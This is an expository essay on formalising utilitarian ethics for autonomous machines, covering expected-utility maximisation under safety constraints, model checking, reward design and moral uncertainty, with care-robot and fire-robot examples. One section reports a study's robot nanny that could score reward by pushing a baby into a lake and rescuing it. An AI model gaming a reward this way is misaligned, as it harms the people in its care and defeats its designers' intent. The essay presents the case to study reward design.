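# Formalising utilitarian ethics for autonomous machines: optimal action under safety constraints as a verification problem

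## What does it mean to prove that a machine does the most good it safely can?

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy, and aims to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers that together describe 48 such machines, and classifies the machines by moral theory, among other things. Utilitarianism is an attractive theory for machines because it defines right action as maximising a quantity, which computers do well. Safety engineers instead set limits that a system must obey, whatever it would gain by breaking them. Combining the two approaches gives the mathematical problem of maximising the quantity within the limits, and one can then try to prove that a proposed solution is correct.

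Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act produces more total well-being. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of an agent who can perform any of seven acts, each leading to a different world. An act is right if its world has the most total well-being of the seven, or ties for the most. The agent only has to make the world as good as its own options allow. This suits a machine, because its designers can usually list those options.

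The picture needs two adjustments before a machine can use it. First, a machine cannot know which world an act will bring about. If utility is a number for how good an outcome is, the machine must work with expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists, among the claims of the classic utilitarians, that rightness depends on actual consequences, not likely ones, so a machine that maximises expected utility follows a modified theory. Second, a machine acts many times, so we evaluate its policy, a rule that assigns to each state an action or a lottery between actions.

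With a safety limit added, the whole problem fits on one line:

maximise V(s₀, π) over all policies π that satisfy φ

Here s₀ is the starting state, π is a policy, V(s₀, π) is the expected utility of following π from s₀, and φ is the safety property. A policy that satisfies φ is feasible. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the problem in this form. In their example of a home-care robot, the utility represents the robot's mission, and the constraint represents respect for private spaces and notions of decency. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reaches a similar formulation from moral philosophy. It requires an action to create at least as much utility as any *ethical* action available, where "ethical" already excludes actions that one could not generalise or that violate someone's autonomy.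 Both formulations exclude forbidden options before comparing the utility of the rest.

To prove that a machine does the most good it safely can, we need a model of the world, a utility function, a safety property, and a policy or a program that implements one. The claim is neither true nor false until someone has specified what can happen, how good each outcome is, what counts as safe, and how the machine chooses its actions.

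### The care robot

Consider a care robot that carries medicine to a patient. It has two routes.

| Route | What can happen | Expected utility | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a ward | delivers on time (probability 0.9, utility 10) or hits a person (probability 0.1, utility −20) | 7 | 0.1 |
| Long way round | delivers for certain, but later (utility 4) | 4 | 0 |

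The expected utility of the shortcut is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7. Under the plain utilitarian rule, the robot takes the shortcut, since 7 is more than the 4 it would get from the long way. If we add a rule against any risk of collision, the shortcut is no longer feasible, and the long way is the best feasible option because it is the only one left. The added rule lowers expected utility by 3 units on every trip.

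A designer could get the same behaviour without the rule by counting a collision as worse than −50. The shortcut would then be worth less than 4, and the robot would go the long way. But that result depends on how much the delivery is worth. If the medicine is urgent, so that arriving on time is worth 100, and a collision counts as −60, the shortcut is worth 84 and the robot goes through the ward again. A hard constraint would still rule out the shortcut, because a policy must meet it however much utility would come from breaking it.

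Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, make a moral case for keeping such limits separate. They describe a hospital robot that serves three patients and must either resuscitate one of them now or return to its charging station. If it resuscitates the patient, it will not have enough power to get back, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. With suitable numbers, leaving to recharge has the higher expected utility. Baum and colleagues object that some ethicists would still require the robot to save the patient in front of it, and that people who saw it turn away would not trust it. They grant that a full moral agent could include the loss of trust in its utilities, but argue that present machines are not such agents, that many people reject consequentialism, and that the public wants guarantees in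 advance. A utilitarian can accept most of this as a point about how to build trustworthy machines without accepting it as a point about what is right.

### States, policies and values

The usual model for such choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The care robot's MDP has four states: the start, delivery on time, delivery by the long way, and collision. Two actions are available at the start, and entering the other three states gives rewards of 10, 4 and −20 respectively. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, one of them a hazard. When it tries to go east from a certain square, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where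 it is with probability 0.4, so it may face the same decision again.

A policy settles every choice in the model. "At the start, take the shortcut" is a complete policy for the care robot. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. The value function gives the expected total utility from each state onward under the policy. At the care robot's start it is 7 under the shortcut policy and 4 under the other. (For tasks that never end, modellers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that the total stays finite.)

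With long sequences of choices one cannot read the best policy off a table of routes. The Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the best achievable value of a state, V⋆(s), to the best values of the states that may follow it:

V⋆(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + V⋆(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, where P is the probability of reaching s′ and R is the reward on entering it. For the care robot, the equation gives V⋆(start) = max(7, 4) = 7.

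A children's board game shows how the equation works over several moves. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. A small version has two kinds of fruit and a die with four equally likely faces: one for each fruit, a basket that allows a free choice, and the raven, which moves a step closer. Suppose that one apple and two cherries are left and the raven is two steps away. If the basket comes up, the best choice is a cherry, which leaves a 19/24 chance of winning, compared with 20/27 for the apple. The value of the position before the throw is the average over the four faces: 20/27 for the apple, 19/24 for the cherry, 19/24 for the basket and 13/36 for the raven, which comes to 145/216, or about 0.67. Storm, the program the paper describes, does the same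 calculation for the full game, which has about 22,500 states, and finds that the best policy wins with probability 0.63.

The equation contains no safety property. A rule against any risk is easy to add by deleting every action that could lead to a collision, or to a state from which one can no longer rule out a collision, and solving the equation for the remaining actions. A limit such as "at most 5% risk" is harder to add because it applies to the whole run, so the risk allowed in one choice depends on the risk in all the others.

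### Stating the limit and checking it

Model checking exhaustively and automatically tests whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. For the care robot, a model checker would examine all four states and report whether any run can end in a collision. Probabilistic model checking also computes how likely such runs are. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), model checking is rigorous enough to provide guarantees for all possible events in the system, which in practice means all events in the model.

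The checker needs the property in a formal language. A common one is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. The statement "a collision occurs with probability at most 0.05" becomes

P≤0.05 [ F collision ]

where F stands for "at some point in the future". The long way satisfies this formula and the shortcut does not. With 0.1 in place of 0.05 both routes would qualify, and the best feasible policy would again be the shortcut. PCTL can also express deadlines. For the robot on the grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write a formula for reaching the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. Such thresholds can look arbitrary, as Makarova and Abbas admit, but in engineering they often come from the failure rates of components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable in a given use.

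### Finding a policy and proving that it qualifies

Synthesis means searching for a policy that solves the formula at the top, while verification means proving that a given policy solves it.

To prove that a candidate policy is safe, one applies it to the MDP and checks φ on the resulting Markov chain, without considering any other policy. Proving that it is the best is harder, because one must show that V(s₀, π′) ≤ V(s₀, π) for every feasible policy π′.

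"Verification" also has a stricter meaning. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the verification problem for an MDP as showing that a property holds under *every* policy, and the synthesis problem as finding one policy under which it holds. The care robot's limit of 0.05 fails verification in this sense because the robot could take the shortcut, which breaks the limit, but synthesis succeeds because the long way satisfies it. A designer who can prove the property for every policy need not worry about which one the robot learns, but if that proof fails, safety depends on the particular policy.

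The emphasis has moved from checking towards synthesis. PCTL began as a tool for questions such as the reliability of computer networks. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) report in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that the recent trend is to generate "correct-by-construction" policies from a formal specification, most visibly in robotics. In one long-running project, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran this kind of computation repeatedly inside their control software as their maps changed.

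Existing tools can already solve problems of the constrained form. Volk and colleagues use Storm to find the longest expected game of Orchard among all policies that win with probability at least 0.6. The longest expected game is 22.3 rounds without that condition and shorter with it. They also examine a finished policy. Under the policy that maximises the chance of winning, the players collect all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, whereas a policy chosen only for collecting the cherries achieves 0.91. The winning policy is therefore optimal for one utility function and well short of optimal for another, so a claim of optimality means little unless the utility function is specified.

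Even with a good synthesis method, verification is needed unless every policy comes from a solver with a correctness guarantee and the robot's program carries it out exactly. Many robots instead run large learned policies without such a guarantee, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies the size and complexity of these policies as a bottleneck for many verification methods. Solvers also contain bugs, which is one reason to want a certificate, meaning data that let a simple independent check confirm a result without repeating the search.

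### Why testing is not enough

Engineers could also test the robot by running it. Suppose it makes ten trips through the ward and hits nobody. This is weak evidence of safety, because a robot with a 0.1 probability of collision per trip would still complete all ten without a collision about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A longer series of collision-free trips would rule out a risk as high as 0.1, but no series, however long, can establish that the risk is zero, as the rule against any risk requires.

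Rare harms make the problem harder. Kalra and Paddock estimated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Even a deterministic machine can have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs of inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness must use knowledge of how the mechanism works inside.

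It is harder to show by testing that a robot always acts optimally than that it always acts safely. A trial gives information only about the policy the robot followed, but to show that a policy is optimal, we have to compare it with all the others. A model with 20 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. Makarova and Abbas compared every policy one by one to obtain a reference answer, but only in models with four and six states. A proof can use the model's structure instead of checking each policy. If there is no safety limit and the task is sure to end, a policy whose values satisfy the Bellman equation is at least as good as every other policy. Confirming the equation in the 20-state model takes 80 comparisons, one for each state and action.

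The proof establishes a conditional statement. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that many specifications have this form, in which the system *assumes* some properties and *guarantees* others. Most of the assumptions come from the model, and small errors in it can matter a great deal. In Orchard, the best achievable chance of winning is 0.63 with a fair die, where each face has probability 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let these probabilities vary by up to 1/36 in either direction, that chance ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. For the care robot, the shortcut is worth 10 − 30p, where p is the probability of a collision in the ward, so it exceeds the other route's value of 4 only if p is below 0.2. The proof that the shortcut maximises expected utility assumes that p = 0.1. If the true figure were 0.25, the proof would still be valid for that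 model, but the robot would choose a route worth 2.5 over one worth 4.

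## How is a utilitarian principle turned into numbers and a rule of choice?

The simplest utilitarian rule of choice gives every available plan a score and keeps the plans with the highest one. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, write it like this:

permissible plans = { π in Π : goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for every π′ in Π }

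Here a plan π is a fixed sequence of actions, Π is the set of available plans, and goodness(π) is the number assigned to the plan's final state. If several plans tie for best, all of them are permissible. The rule does not account for chance, since each plan has a single known final state.

Limarga and colleagues apply the utilitarian principle to a robot in a building with a fire on the top floor and employees inside. The robot can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire or call the fire department. The employees will get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows as long as the fire burns. If the robot uses each action at most once, it has 15 possible plans.

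| What goodness measures | Permissible plans |
|---|---|
| Uninjured employees only | All five plans that begin with evacuation |
| Injuries and fire damage in one score | Evacuate then extinguish; extinguish then evacuate; either of these followed by a call |
| Employees first, then the building | Evacuate then extinguish; the same followed by a call |

With the measure that counts only employees, the robot may evacuate everyone and let the building burn down. The combined score rules that out, but it makes extinguishing first exactly as good as evacuating first, although people get hurt in the meantime. The tie depends on the weights. A slightly larger penalty for injuries would require the robot to evacuate first, while a slightly larger reward for saving the building would make that choice wrong. Limarga and colleagues admit that they have no straightforward way to compare injured people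 with burning buildings. Their last measure avoids the comparison by giving safety strict priority, which works much like a constraint. It applies the rule first to all 15 plans with safety as the score, and then to the five remaining plans with damage as the score.

### Fifteen tests of the rule

Limarga and colleagues test this rule and four rival principles against 15 properties. They draw eight from moral philosophy and adapt seven from social choice theory, which studies how groups and individuals choose among options. The utilitarian rule satisfies 10 of the 15.

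| Property | What it requires | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans that end in the same state are equally permissible | yes |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | yes |
| Aggregationism | Any plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | yes |
| Independence | A permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | no |
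| Beneficence | A permissible plan leaves things better than at the start | no |
| Positive responsibility | Plans that bring about the same new facts are equally permissible | no |
| Negative responsibility | Plans that leave the same old facts in place are equally permissible | no |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan whose harms are all among its harms | no |
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | yes |
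| Iteration | Applying the rule again to the permissible plans removes none of them | yes |
| Cut | Deleting only impermissible plans leaves every permissible plan permissible | yes |
| Aizerman | Deleting only impermissible plans makes no other plan permissible | yes |
| Chernoff | Deleting any plans leaves the remaining permissible ones permissible | yes |
| Sen | If two sets of plans share a permissible plan, any plan permissible within their overlap is permissible in both | yes |
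| Arrow | If a permissible plan survives a deletion, the permissible plans are exactly the old ones that survive | yes |

The failures occur because the rule compares plans with each other. A plan is no longer permitted once a better one is available, which violates independence. When every plan makes matters worse, the rule permits the least bad one, which violates beneficence. The rule also violates harmlessness, because a plan with fewer harms may also do less good.

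Consistency preservation holds because any finite set of numbers has a largest member, whereas an infinite set of ever better plans would have no best one. The harm-based principles that Limarga and colleagues formalise lack this property. Their principle of harm avoidance forbids every harm that at least one available plan would avoid. Suppose the fire robot counts both injury and damage as harms. If it evacuates first, the building is damaged, and if it extinguishes first, employees are injured. Each plan causes a harm that the other avoids, so no plan is permissible. As Limarga and colleagues suggest, this result may accurately describe a moral dilemma, but it gives the robot no guidance.

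Harm avoidance also lacks the Aizerman property. In the fire example, if the robot's planner never considers extinguishing first, every remaining plan causes damage. Unavoidable damage is permissible under harm avoidance, so evacuating first becomes permissible only because the planner omitted an option. Under the utilitarian rule, a planner can discard plans it knows to be impermissible without changing the final answer.

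Yet the ten properties hold for any goodness function, including one that counts only the profits of the robot's manufacturer, so they do not single out utilitarianism. The rule's moral content comes entirely from the numbers the goodness function assigns. Limarga and colleagues motivate aggregationism by the idea that general welfare is the sum of individual welfare, but their formula for aggregationism has no terms for individuals.

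### Where the numbers come from

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. With finitely many outcomes, assigning utilities is easy, because one can rank the outcomes from worst to best and number them in that order. Hibbard adds that utilities can express rules and resolve conflicts between them by giving a lower number to an outcome that violates the more important rule.

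Ranks alone do not measure how much better one outcome is than another. The standard remedy, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility lies 70% of the way up from C's to A's. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that these utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one may multiply them all by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so we cannot tell whether a patient who gains 10 has gained more than one who gains 5.

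Such numbers also measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is good for them or for others. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* illustrates this with the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers used the responses to infer how much utility people assign to outcomes such as saving a young person rather than an old one. If a culture valued members of a minority less, the inferred utilities would reflect that prejudice. The website's designers left race out of the scenarios, an ethical decision they could not have made from response data alone. A classical utilitarian wants utility to measure something valuable in itself, such as happiness, and preferences are at best a rough indicator of that.

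### Adding utilities across people

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a compact version with three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences have a utility function, U₁ to Uₖ.
2. The group's preferences also have a utility function, U_G.
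3. If every individual has the same expected utility under two lotteries, so does the group.

It follows that U_G is a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. By premise 3, the group's expected utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each individual's expected utility and also the group's. A function that preserves averages in this way must be linear, apart from the constant, so it is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

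The premises so far don't require the weights to be equal or even positive. *Measure of Morality* makes them positive by strengthening premise 3 to require that the group favour whatever benefits someone and harms nobody. It also adds impartiality, which means that swapping people's utilities leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Impartiality makes the weights equal, but only if the utilities already share a common unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise finds that a later version of the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of the utilities are meaningful. A designer must therefore supply the comparison between people's utilities from outside the theorem.

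*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists two long-running disputes about the premises. One concerns the theorem's ethical meaning. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being, so their sum need not be the total well-being that utilitarians care about.

The other dispute concerns distribution. Suppose a care robot has one dose of medicine for two patients. Giving it all to Ann yields utilities of 10 for her and 0 for Ben, giving it all to Ben yields the reverse, and splitting it yields 5 each. Every option has a total of 10, and so does tossing a coin for the dose. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss can be fairer than favouring one person, although the sum ranks them equally. Others would insist on splitting the dose, because every other option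 leaves one patient with nothing. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, also selects the split. This rule is incompatible with premise 3, because it ranks the split above the coin toss even though each patient has an expected utility of 5 under both. *Grounding Value Alignment* mentions the Rawlsian rule as an alternative but adopts the sum as close enough for many practical purposes.

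*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the condition linking individual and group preferences is only slightly violated, the rule is still approximately a weighted sum. This helps a designer with noisy preference data, but it does not answer someone who rejects premise 3 on grounds of fairness.

### Can one scale hold everything?

A sum also needs a common scale for different kinds of good and harm. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death. A robot that can prevent either one death or eleven injuries must then prevent the injuries. Counting a death as −10,000 raises the break-even point to 1,000 injuries, but with any finite value, enough injuries still outweigh a death.

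The designer could count each injury at 80% of the one before. The total for injuries would then never go beyond −50, and no number of them would outweigh a death. But the twenty-first victim's injury would count for only about 0.12 instead of 10, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality. Alternatively, the robot could rank outcomes by deaths and use injuries only to break ties, as the fire robot does with employees and the building. It would then accept a million injuries to prevent one death. Whichever scheme the designer picks, most people would find some of its implications wrong.

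Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, describe an agent that holds several values, such as privacy and law enforcement, and sets a minimum for each instead of putting them on a common scale. In their example, the minimum is 1 for the first value and 2 for the second. A proposition that scores 2 and 1 fails, because a surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. Propositions that score 2 and 2, 3 and 2, or 1 and 3 pass, and the agent aims for states in which such propositions hold. This is a satisficing form of consequentialism, meaning that it accepts outcomes that are good enough. It avoids awkward exchange rates between values, but it does not rank the options that pass, so a robot cannot use it to find the one that does the most good.

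### Scoring states or whole histories

Limarga and colleagues' rule evaluates a plan only by its final state, while the rewards in an MDP also depend on the steps along the way. Both approaches can go wrong when it matters how the robot reached that state.

*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny near a lake. A state in which someone has rescued the baby is worth 0.5, and a state in which the baby is in the water is worth −0.2, a small penalty because the baby might not drown. The robot gets 0 if it leaves the baby alone, but −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 if it pushes the baby in and then rescues it. It can gain another 0.3 each time it repeats this.

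Yun and colleagues propose scoring the whole sequence of states and compare three ways of doing so. For example, one robot might find a baby in the water and rescue it, while another does the same but then pushes the baby back in and rescues it again.

| Score | One rescue | Rescue, push, rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of the states | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Blame: average of the losses, ignoring the starting state | 0 | −0.1 |
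| Blame, discounted for repeated states | 0 | −0.05 |

The average fails to discourage the push. Both blame scores discourage it, but they never rise above zero, so a robot that rescues a baby gets 0, the same score as the sequence that stops at the start with the baby still in the water. The robot gets a negative score here only if it leaves for home (−0.15).

Yun and colleagues also list nine desirable properties for such scores, and none of their three scores has them all. For example, all three lack the property that repeated losses should hurt more and more. No score could have all nine, because one property requires a sequence with a single state to score 0 and another requires it to score that state's utility.

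A utilitarian could repair the example without scoring histories by rewarding the baby's safety instead of the rescue. If safety is worth 0.5 at every step, whether or not a rescue came before it, pushing the baby in only loses utility. Other goals, such as keeping a promise or taking turns, depend on the past, and for these one can add a memory to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, small automata that record just enough of the past to turn a history-dependent reward back into a step-by-step one. In its mining example, the reward at the last step is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine only needs to store which metal it was. The number of states grows quickly as the memory gets larger. A robot with 100 possible locations that must remember which of ten rooms it has visited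 needs 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where machines learn policies from rewards, accept Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. According to the summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same step before two futures shrinks the difference between them by a constant factor and changes nothing else.

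These conditions exclude some of the moral views above. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks that no number of injuries could equal a death cannot express this view as a reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found that a Markov reward cannot express some quite ordinary tasks. Suppose a robot passes two doors and must leave exactly one open, no matter which. A reward would have to make both acceptable policies optimal and all others worse. But if both are optimal, then opening and shutting are each a best action at each door, so opening both doors or shutting both is also optimal. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. Both tasks become expressible if the state also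 records what the robot did before.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and constructs one if it does. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

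Adding memory does not solve the problem in every case. Skalse and Abate consider agents with several rewards, for instance one for safety and one for the mission, and ask when a single reward can reproduce the agent's ranking of all policies. They prove that this is possible only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards, and they compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem. A utilitarian sum of well-being meets this condition. Except in degenerate cases, strict priority fails it, and so does a rule that maximises one reward subject to a minimum on another, which has the same form as the problem of doing the most good within a safety limit. A limit such as "at most 5% risk" applies to all possible runs together, so a record of one run's past cannot show whether the policy respects it.

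The result concerns the ranking of all policies, which is a demanding standard. With a large enough collision penalty, the care robot's best policy was the same as under the safety rule. Skalse and Abate defend the standard by arguing that an algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters too.

Skalse and Abate also prove that rewards cannot, in general, express goals about what is possible. For example, "Always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to keep a way back open, whether or not it ever returns. In a known environment, a reward could penalise every state from which return is impossible, but no single reward works in every environment. Such requirements can be written directly in temporal logics such as CTL, the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL. This is a good reason to write a safety property as a formula and keep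 it separate from the utility function. Skalse and Abate add that specialised algorithms already exist for many of the goals that a single reward cannot express, including strict priorities and minimum thresholds.

### Two early designs

In *The Utilibot Project* (2005), Cloos proposed a household robot, designed only on paper, that would maximise human well-being. Two probabilistic networks would model the user's health and the hazards of the home, and a third would add the robot's possible actions and their utilities. A planner would then turn the result into an MDP and solve it for the best policy. The first version would mop floors, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while watching a single user for signs of heart attack or stroke. In an emergency it would call for help and provide aspirin and oxygen. The calculation would not include a second person until the third version.

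Critics of utilitarian machines had objected that no one can calculate all the consequences of an act. Cloos replied that utilitarianism is a standard of rightness, and that a machine may use a separate procedure, expected utility, to decide what to do. He also rejected the motion restrictions and other fixed safeguards that designers had built into an earlier care robot. In his view, a robot should be safe because it values human health, so the Utilibot has a utility function and no separate safety property.

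Cloos's scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs, and he argued that it is not arbitrary because normal values for vital signs are facts about the species. He suggested −800 for a body temperature of 104°F (40°C). If these are the utilities of final outcomes, a gamble with a probability p of death and otherwise perfect health has an expected utility of 1000 − 2000p, which is more than −800 whenever p is below 0.9. The robot would therefore choose an 89% risk of death for its user over the certainty of that fever. Medical facts can fix the ends of the scale, but placing a fever between them takes a moral judgement.

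Cloos began with one user, but Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018, lightly revised from a 2015 article) is an attempt to include everyone. Preference utilitarianism holds that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible. Earlier formal versions took the list of individuals and their utility functions as given, but the physical world contains only matter, with no labels for who counts or what they want. Oesterheld therefore used a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change by a fixed rule, and treated every pattern in a finite set of cells as something that might have preferences.

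To work out what a pattern "wants", he applied Bayes' theorem:

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern)

Here u is a utility function over whole histories of the universe. P(pattern | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would choose this pattern, and P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. A pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The total to maximise is the sum of welfare over all patterns at all times. Patterns without a purpose should mostly get constant utility functions, which don't affect any choice.

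The definition determines whose well-being counts without a prior list of persons, but Oesterheld acknowledges that it leaves several problems open. Doubling a pattern's utility function doubles its influence on the sum without changing its preferences, and he sets aside this problem of comparing utilities between patterns. The infinite sum may have no finite value, or its value may depend on the order of its terms. Trivial patterns with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check because no computer can evaluate the formula even for a toy universe.

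## What is the best action when outcomes are uncertain?

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has an expected utility of 90.

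Jill should surely prescribe drug A. Yet A is certainly not the best option in fact, because one of B and C would cure John. The word "best" therefore needs a qualification, since it can mean best in fact, best in expectation given the probabilities that the evidence supports, or best in expectation given what the agent believes. The best drug can be different in each sense. Suppose, for example, that C is the cure, that the medical literature favours neither B nor C, and that Jill has misread it and is 99% sure of B.

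| Meaning of "best" | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Best drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | 90 | −100 | 100 | C |
| In expectation, given the evidence | 90 | 0 | 0 | A |
| In expectation, given Jill's beliefs | 90 | 98 | −98 | B |

The encyclopedia gives two reasons why the first meaning cannot be the only one that matters. We would blame Jill for prescribing B or C even if she happened to pick the cure, and advice to prescribe whichever drug is in fact best is useless to someone who doesn't know which it is. Telling her to do whatever is *most likely* to be best does not help either, since drug A has no chance of being best.

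If a robot plans with the same model that its designers use to prove its policy optimal, its beliefs match the model's probabilities. The proof shows only that the policy is optimal in expected utility under those probabilities, so a different action may still turn out better.

Cloos relied on the difference between actual and expected utility when he defended the Utilibot. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that using expected utility makes utilitarianism no more practical. A doctor who wants to find the best act needs to know the consequences of each option, but one who wants to calculate expected utilities needs to know every *possible* outcome of each option, with its value and probability. A doctor in the United States could choose among at least 24,000 prescription drugs, in any dose and combination, and each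 choice could lead to thousands of futures. A robot can do the calculation only because its designers have already reduced the problem to a short list of actions and outcomes, so the designers face Feldman's difficulty when they decide what to leave out.

### The case for the average

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses an older dilemma about theft. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and a new supply arrives in two hours. He has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour without insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. If he takes it, it may not be enough to save him, and Carla may turn out to need it. Each death counts as −10.

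| Outcome | Utility | Probability if Hal steals | Probability if Hal waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Only Hal dies | −10 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Only Carla dies | −10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both die | −20 | 0.1 | 0 |

Hal survives two hours of waiting with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing at once has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Hal could also wait for an hour and then steal if he is still alive, for an expected utility of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. Stealing at once is the best of the three options.

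One reason to trust the average is that it predicts what happens over many cases. Among 1,000 separate pairs of neighbours facing this choice, about 500 people would die if everyone in Hal's position stole, and about 840 if they all waited. This argument is weaker for a choice someone makes only once, or for a disaster that would prevent any further choices.

Another argument starts from axioms about which options are permissible. The sure-thing principle concerns an event that the agent cannot influence. If the agent ought to choose an option supposing that the event occurs, and also supposing that it doesn't, then the agent ought to choose that option. Continuity requires that an impermissible option stay impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. Together with a few further axioms, these imply that the permissible options maximise the expected value of some utility function.

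The theorem does not require this function to be total well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian could use any increasing function of the total, including one that makes them cautious about risk. In the insulin case, waiting becomes the better choice if the utility of both people dying is below −54. But the second death would then add more than four times as much disutility as the first, which many utilitarians would find hard to justify.

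### What the average leaves out

If lives are valued in the usual way, a 1-in-1,000 risk that 1,000 people will die is exactly as bad as one certain death. Hansson (2007) objects in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that this leaves no room for special caution about improbable catastrophes. Stealing carries a 10% risk of two deaths, while waiting can lead to at most one. The expected utilities of −5 and −8.4 do not show this difference.

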